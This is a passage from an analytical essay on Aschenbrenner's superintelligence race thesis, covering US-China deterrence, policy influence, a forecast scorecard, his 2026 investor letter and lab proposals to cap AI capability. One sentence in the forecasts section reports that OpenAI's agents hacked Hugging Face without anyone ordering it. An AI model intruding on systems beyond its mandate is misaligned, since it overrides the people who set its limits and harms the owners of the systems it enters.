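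But the result depends heavily on the 2 points for racing alone. Someone who thinks that America could probably align a superintelligence, and that China wouldn't attack first, might score it at 12. Racing then becomes the better choice whatever the other country does, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race although both would be better off if neither did. That is close to how Aschenbrenner sees the situation. The mathematics can't show which view is right, because the two views differ on alignment and the risk of war, which determine the numbers.

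Their hopes for verification are also rather optimistic. They say inspectors could easily distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI, as past arms agreements have required. That would be easy if the project were in a secret compound in the desert, but today the companies that build the most capable models also sell them to the public. Rendall and colleagues raise the longer-term difficulty that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

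Hendrycks and colleagues rely less on agreements and more on threats. They call their version of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If a country tried to monopolise superintelligence, its rivals would cripple the project, because they would be in danger whether the country kept control of its AI or lost it. The rivals might start by spying, then have insiders tamper with the training data or hackers quietly spoil a training run. If that didn't work, they could openly attack the cooling systems or power plants and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres.

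Defending against all this would be very difficult. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, would push the project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and could still be sabotaged during construction. They think an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would alarm China from the start, because satellites would easily spot it and many of the top researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals.

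They want governments to make this deterrent more stable by spelling out how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see what goes on inside them. The need for such measures shows a weakness in the comparison with nuclear weapons. A nuclear launch is hard to mistake for anything else, but nobody has agreed which training run would count as a bid for dominance. Cyberattacks also might not stop a determined country, which could keep copies of its models in many places. And if America threatened nuclear retaliation for attacks on its data centres, as Aschenbrenner thinks it may have to, China would need to be very sure of itself before it attacked.

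Rendall and colleagues also report the view of James Fearon, a political scientist, that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, China would have much less reason to strike first and America less reason to race.

### Is China racing, and how far behind is it?

Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is trying to beat America to superintelligence, and they don't yet see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, who concludes in his chapter "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2026) that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". America has itself behaved inconsistently, repeatedly loosening its export controls on advanced chips and allowing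 Nvidia to sell its H200 processors to China under certain conditions.

Public statements are limited evidence about what a government may be doing in secret, and they can change. Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Aschenbrenner's argument doesn't require China to have been racing in 2024, because he predicted that it would start once it understood the stakes. If China still hasn't started, that doesn't refute him, but it suggests that there is more time for diplomacy than he allowed.

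The size of the American lead is a bigger problem for Aschenbrenner. In December 2026 the best models that anyone can download are Chinese, and they are some months behind the strongest American ones. The comparison is imperfect, because American companies have better models they haven't released, and a country could have a good model without enough chips to run millions of copies. Still, a lead of some months is shorter than the one to two years he wanted for safety work.

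The small gap is also a problem for the sceptics. If China has come this close through ordinary commercial competition, it could become a serious rival soon after its government decided to race. Critics can still fairly say that America shouldn't provoke that decision.

### Other middle positions

Several of Aschenbrenner's critics hold positions that, like AGI realism, fall between those of the pause advocates and the accelerationists. Some of these critics agree with him about a lot.

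Of these critics, Hendrycks and colleagues are closest to Aschenbrenner's position. They too call superintelligence a matter of national security, and they reject both a hands-off policy and a voluntary moratorium, which they think countries would break without verification and the threat of force. But they oppose a government project that seeks a monopoly. Their "Multipolar Strategy" includes deterrence by sabotage and keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and rogue states, partly by tracking the chips. It also includes competing with China in the economy and in weapons such as drones, and making more chips at home in case of a war over Taiwan.

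Katzke and Futerman say that America can keep a general technological advantage over China without racing to superintelligence. They note that this was the dominant view in American politics when they wrote. America could go on developing useful AI while it negotiated a verified agreement not to build superintelligence. Both this policy and verification require a distinction between useful AI and work towards superintelligence, which is difficult to draw. For example, a system that automates AI research would be extremely valuable commercially, but it is also the first step in Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion.

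Rendall and colleagues want America to improve AI safety both on its own and together with China. They think joint safety research might work even if more ambitious agreements fail, and discuss proposals to develop the kinds of AI that favour defenders over attackers.

A government could also treat only some uses of AI as security matters, such as models that can help design biological weapons or systems that control nuclear forces, and leave the rest to ordinary regulation. That would avoid turning every Chinese advance into an emergency. It would also reflect the fact that most wars are limited, and better technology often isn't enough to win them. America had overwhelming technological superiority in Afghanistan and still withdrew in 2021, because it was never willing to commit everything it had. Aschenbrenner would answer that superintelligence would make victory so easy that this kind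 of restraint would no longer matter. If he is right, a narrow policy would leave America vulnerable, because the most dangerous capability would be the general ability to do research.

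## Influence on American policy and how the forecasts stand

Aschenbrenner changed how people in Silicon Valley and Washington talk about AI, but there is little evidence that he changed American policy. Several policies resemble his proposals, but most have other known origins or no clear link to him. The Trump administration's policies on data centres in the Gulf and chip sales to China are the opposite of what his second tenet requires.

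### Who credits him

Aschenbrenner gets the clearest credit from Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on AI and national security. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) write that people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years, and that the idea reached the mainstream with Aschenbrenner's "influential manifesto". They spent a year studying how such a project might work and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators and researchers at the leading laboratories.

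Many of their conclusions match Aschenbrenner's. They think Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, so America has no lead until it secures them. They also point out that American agencies can't lawfully spy on American companies, so the Chinese government may sometimes know more about OpenAI's latest work than the American government does.

But the Harrises didn't get these worries from Aschenbrenner. They began investigating the laboratories in 2022 and heard from insiders that foreign states were regularly stealing model weights. One researcher told them that colleagues often joked that their lab was the leading Chinese AI lab. The Harrises' report is good evidence that Aschenbrenner popularized the idea of a government project, but much weaker evidence that he persuaded them of it.

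Aschenbrenner found prominent readers. Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, recommended the series on X in September 2024, and The Free Press used his warning to open an article about who should control dangerous AI. Fortune (2025) likened his ambition to that of George Kennan, the diplomat whose "Long Telegram" of 1946 warned Washington about the Soviet Union, but also cited an AI governance expert who said Aschenbrenner's ideas weren't new. Kennan, however, was writing from inside the government to officials who went on to adopt much of his advice. Much more is publicly known about who read Aschenbrenner than about what they then decided.

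### Policies that resemble his

In November 2024, five months after the series came out, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published its annual report. The report's first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary to give them the highest priority for industrial supplies.

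The commission's recommendation is close to the Project, which Aschenbrenner also expected to rely on contractors. The timing makes some influence likely, but the recommendation doesn't mention him, and the Manhattan Project was an obvious comparison that others had been making for years. The Harrises cite the commission and Aschenbrenner together without claiming that one led to the other. The recommendation also leaves out his third tenet, as it contains nothing about alignment or about using a lead to slow down. Congress has not set up the programme.

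Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" of democracies in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024). The allies would secure their chip supply, build powerful AI quickly and keep the necessary hardware from their adversaries. They would then have military superiority and could offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported them. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, as Aschenbrenner had done in June, but credits the strategy to a forthcoming RAND paper. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) mentions that Aschenbrenner's wife is Amodei's chief of staff. Each man therefore probably knew the other's views, but this doesn't show who influenced whom.

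Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The order requires the Department of Energy to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, train AI models on the data, and use AI agents to help test hypotheses and run experiments. The aim is faster research in fields such as energy and materials. Unlike the Project Aschenbrenner describes, the order doesn't make superintelligence a goal or merge the AI companies, and it has no known link to him.

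The Biden administration imposed export controls on advanced chips to China in October 2022, 20 months before Aschenbrenner published the series, so he can at most have given officials another reason to keep them.

### The Gulf and China

Aschenbrenner had opposed building the most important data centres in the Gulf. On a visit there in May 2025, Trump announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI among its users. In November his administration authorised the export of 70,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain. Dubach reports that Stargate UAE, OpenAI's part of the campus, was under construction in May 2026.

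Defenders of these deals can argue that the Gulf sites will mostly run existing models for customers and that Washington sets security conditions. But a company can't run a model in a data centre without putting a copy of its weights there, so Aschenbrenner's worries about theft and seizure still apply.

Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. Dubach counts the loosening of export controls among the political developments that Aschenbrenner got wrong. The dispute over exports to China was still going on in late November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced Congress on the issue.

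The administration says that America must lead, but it often means lead in market share, whereas Aschenbrenner means a lead measured in months or years. Officials who favour selling chips to China argue that America leads if the rest of the world runs its AI on American chips, and that refusing to sell leaves the market to Huawei. The sales may well increase American market share, but they also give Chinese laboratories more computing power with which to catch up.

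### The forecasts in December 2026

Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have been much more accurate than his political ones, as Dubach also found in May. Most of the dated forecasts below come from Situational Awareness's chapter on the Project.

| Forecast made in 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI brings in more than $100 billion a year for big technology companies by 2025 or 2026 | Met, going by the current rate of revenue |
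| AI beats people with PhDs at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026 | Met |
| The first terrifying demonstrations, such as AI hacking critical systems on its own (no firm date) | Largely met for hacking |
| Key AGI breakthroughs leak to China by mid-2026 unless security improves | Unclear; spying is well documented, but its results are not |
| Washington becomes sombre around 2026 or 2027 | Partly met |
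| A government AGI project is under way between late 2026 and 2028 | Not yet, with two years left |
| AI agents begin to automate software engineering and other office work widely by 2027 or 2028 | Well advanced in software, much less so elsewhere |

Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year in October 2026, up from $1 billion at the start of 2025. The figures are from Aschenbrenner's latest letter to investors, as reported by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) in *AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026). OpenAI had put its own rate above $20 billion by the end of 2025, so the combined rate is over $100 billion even if OpenAI hasn't grown since. A current rate is not the same as a year's actual revenue, but the revenue forecast has still held up well, given how extravagant it sounded in 2024.

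AI matched PhD-level experts sooner than Aschenbrenner forecast. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that OpenAI's o3 model was already beating them at advanced science questions. By late 2026, AI systems were solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Stephen Witt of The New Yorker, whom Varun quotes, lists three more successful forecasts: spending on AI infrastructure now rivals the American defence budget, Chinese spies have targeted AI companies, and traditional software firms are struggling.

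In autumn 2025, AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* considered whether such successes vindicate Aschenbrenner's method. It points out that GPT-4.5, which relied mainly on a larger training run, was underwhelming, while o3 was a huge improvement because OpenAI had taught it to reason at length before answering. Aschenbrenner calls this kind of change "unhobbling" and included it in his forecast from the start, so he deserves credit for the result. But unhobbling is the part of his calculation that he could least easily measure, and its importance makes his neat extrapolation of computing power less convincing.

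Aschenbrenner also forecast terrifying demonstrations of AI. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a real intrusion that nobody had ordered, though an AI company's servers are less critical than a power grid.

The economy has changed far less than the AI laboratories have. *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30B betting on AI* (Lutz, 2026) reports that American unemployment was 4.1 per cent in October and that the economy was on course to grow by about 3 per cent for the year, whereas Aschenbrenner has predicted growth of more than 10 per cent. In an August survey, workers who used AI said it saved them about 2 per cent of their time.

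### Has Washington woken up?

Officials now treat the leading models as important to national security. Early in 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on military use. In the spring the White House effectively blocked Anthropic from giving about 70 more companies access to Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, partly because it feared the government wouldn't get enough use of the model. By September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

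Aschenbrenner predicted part of this. The government is deciding who may use a private company's model, which would have seemed far-fetched in 2024. However, he expected officials to ask whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AGI, and these disputes are mostly about access to models that companies have already built. Sanders and Casar want nobody, including the American government, to build a superintelligence.

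Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls for nationalising the AI companies, but he writes from the left and wants to take a dangerous technology away from oligarchs. His reasons have little to do with beating China. If a government project does begin by 2028, some of its supporters may have very different aims from Aschenbrenner's.

### Doubts about AGI by 2027

Much of this would matter less if AGI were decades away. Kannegieter (August 2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, doubted that it would arrive by 2027, partly because he thought language models matched patterns and could not reason. He noted that the best model scored 43 per cent on ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles, while people averaged 84. He also expected trouble from a shortage of good training data, which analysts thought might run out around 2028, and from hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods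 that models produce.

Later results weakened Kannegieter's argument about reasoning. In December 2024 o3 scored 87.5 per cent on a version of the ARC test, although it used an enormous amount of computing power. Whether or not its internal process counts as reasoning, the model solved new puzzles of the kind that Kannegieter had offered as evidence that models did not reason.

He was more accurate about data. He noted that Google DeepMind could train its AlphaGo program through play because every game of Go ends in a clear win or loss, and that most tasks have no such signal. The laboratories have since made much of their progress by training models on mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. This got around the shortage of data, but it also helps explain why AI is much better at some tasks than others. Models still hallucinate, though an agent that can run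 its own code will catch some of its mistakes.

Kannegieter warned that leaders who believe a decisive race will end within three years can justify almost anything, and compared this to the domino theory, which helped draw America into Vietnam. His warning applies whether or not models can reason. An extra decade would leave time for safety research and diplomacy. In 2024 he could cite a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds of automating work like their own by 2060. AI agents already do much of that work at the leading laboratories, so the extra decade is now harder to count on.

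### The 2026 letter and the fund

Aschenbrenner now expects full superintelligence in 2028, about two years earlier than he did in 2024. He made the forecast in a 167-page letter dated 24 November 2026 to investors in his hedge fund, which is also called Situational Awareness. Before then, according to Phoenix's report, he expects Claude to fully automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95 per cent by November, and AI researchers better than any human to arrive by the end of that year. Aschenbrenner concedes that he assumed the curve behind the Claude forecast rather than fitting it to data.

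The evidence so far suggests a strong acceleration in AI progress, though a fairly modest one compared with the growth in code output. *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026), a detailed summary of the letter for Tencent's technology news service, reports that Anthropic's engineers each deliver more than 45 times as much code as in 2024. But METR estimates that by October the company's models were improving at only 1.9 times their earlier speed on well-defined tasks. Aschenbrenner explains the gap by saying that researchers can write 50 times as much code but run only about twice as many experiments, because chips are scarce.

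He now expects about three years' worth of progress in 2027, whereas in 2024 he forecast ten years of algorithmic progress in a single year. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but he has moved the date of superintelligence earlier and expects a gentler acceleration in the year before it.

Aschenbrenner would also gain financially if governments took his advice. His fund has invested in the data centres and power supplies that he urges America to build, and Fortune (2026) reported in March that the fund's largest disclosed holding was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells. The fund's largest private investment is in Anthropic. His financial interest is a good reason to check his claims carefully, though he published most of the argument before the fund made its fortune.

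The fund nearly collapsed in July 2026, when it lost 67 per cent of its value in a month and sold most of its public shares to Citadel, a larger investment firm. Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*, blames heavy borrowing for magnifying the loss when AI shares fell. Dina (2026), in *After a 65% loss, Aschenbrenner bets on Anthropic and against Nvidia*, reports that the fund was still up 88.5 per cent for the year to the end of September. Neither figure is much use for judging whether superintelligence will arrive in 2028, because an investor can profit from demand for chips and electricity without anyone building a superintelligence, or lose money despite being right about AI.

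The published accounts of the letter don't show Aschenbrenner repeating or revising his three tenets. 晓静's summary covers AI progress, revenue and share prices at length but doesn't mention national security, an American lead or alignment. The tenets are also missing from Lutz's account of Witt's November profile in The New Yorker. Aschenbrenner told Witt that he admires Edmund Burke, who predicted that a military strongman would end the French Revolution, and that he fears AI could lead to something similar. That fits his older fear of dictatorship, but he proposed no policy in response.

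In the letter, Aschenbrenner says he thinks Anthropic could be among the most profitable companies in the world by the end of 2027. That fits poorly with his earlier forecast of the Project, in which the laboratories would be merging into a national effort at about that time. Both could happen, since defence contractors also make profits. But an investor who was confident of a government takeover would want to know what it would leave for shareholders.

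### The proposals for limits

The companies have meanwhile begun to discuss slowing down. In 2026, about 1,300 employees of the leading Western laboratories signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research, according to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of several laboratories.

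On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI went further, proposing that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get" (November 2026). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

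Any such agreement needs a way to measure models' ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier". He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it much better at predicting text.

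These proposals fit Aschenbrenner's third tenet well. He wanted developers to stop and check each generation of AI before building the next, and Altman and Brockman would require this before development continues. But he doubted that competing companies could hold back together, which was one of his reasons for wanting the government in charge. If they did so voluntarily, that reason would be much weaker. So far they only have a proposal, and they disagree about how to measure compliance.

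The proposals are harder to reconcile with the second tenet. If only American companies observed the limits, their lead over China would shrink, and Aschenbrenner would accept that only while the lead was large enough. If Chinese companies joined, the result would closely resemble the agreement to go slowly that he called fanciful, and it would need a way to detect violations. Altman and Brockman's willingness never to build superintelligence departs even further from the tenet.
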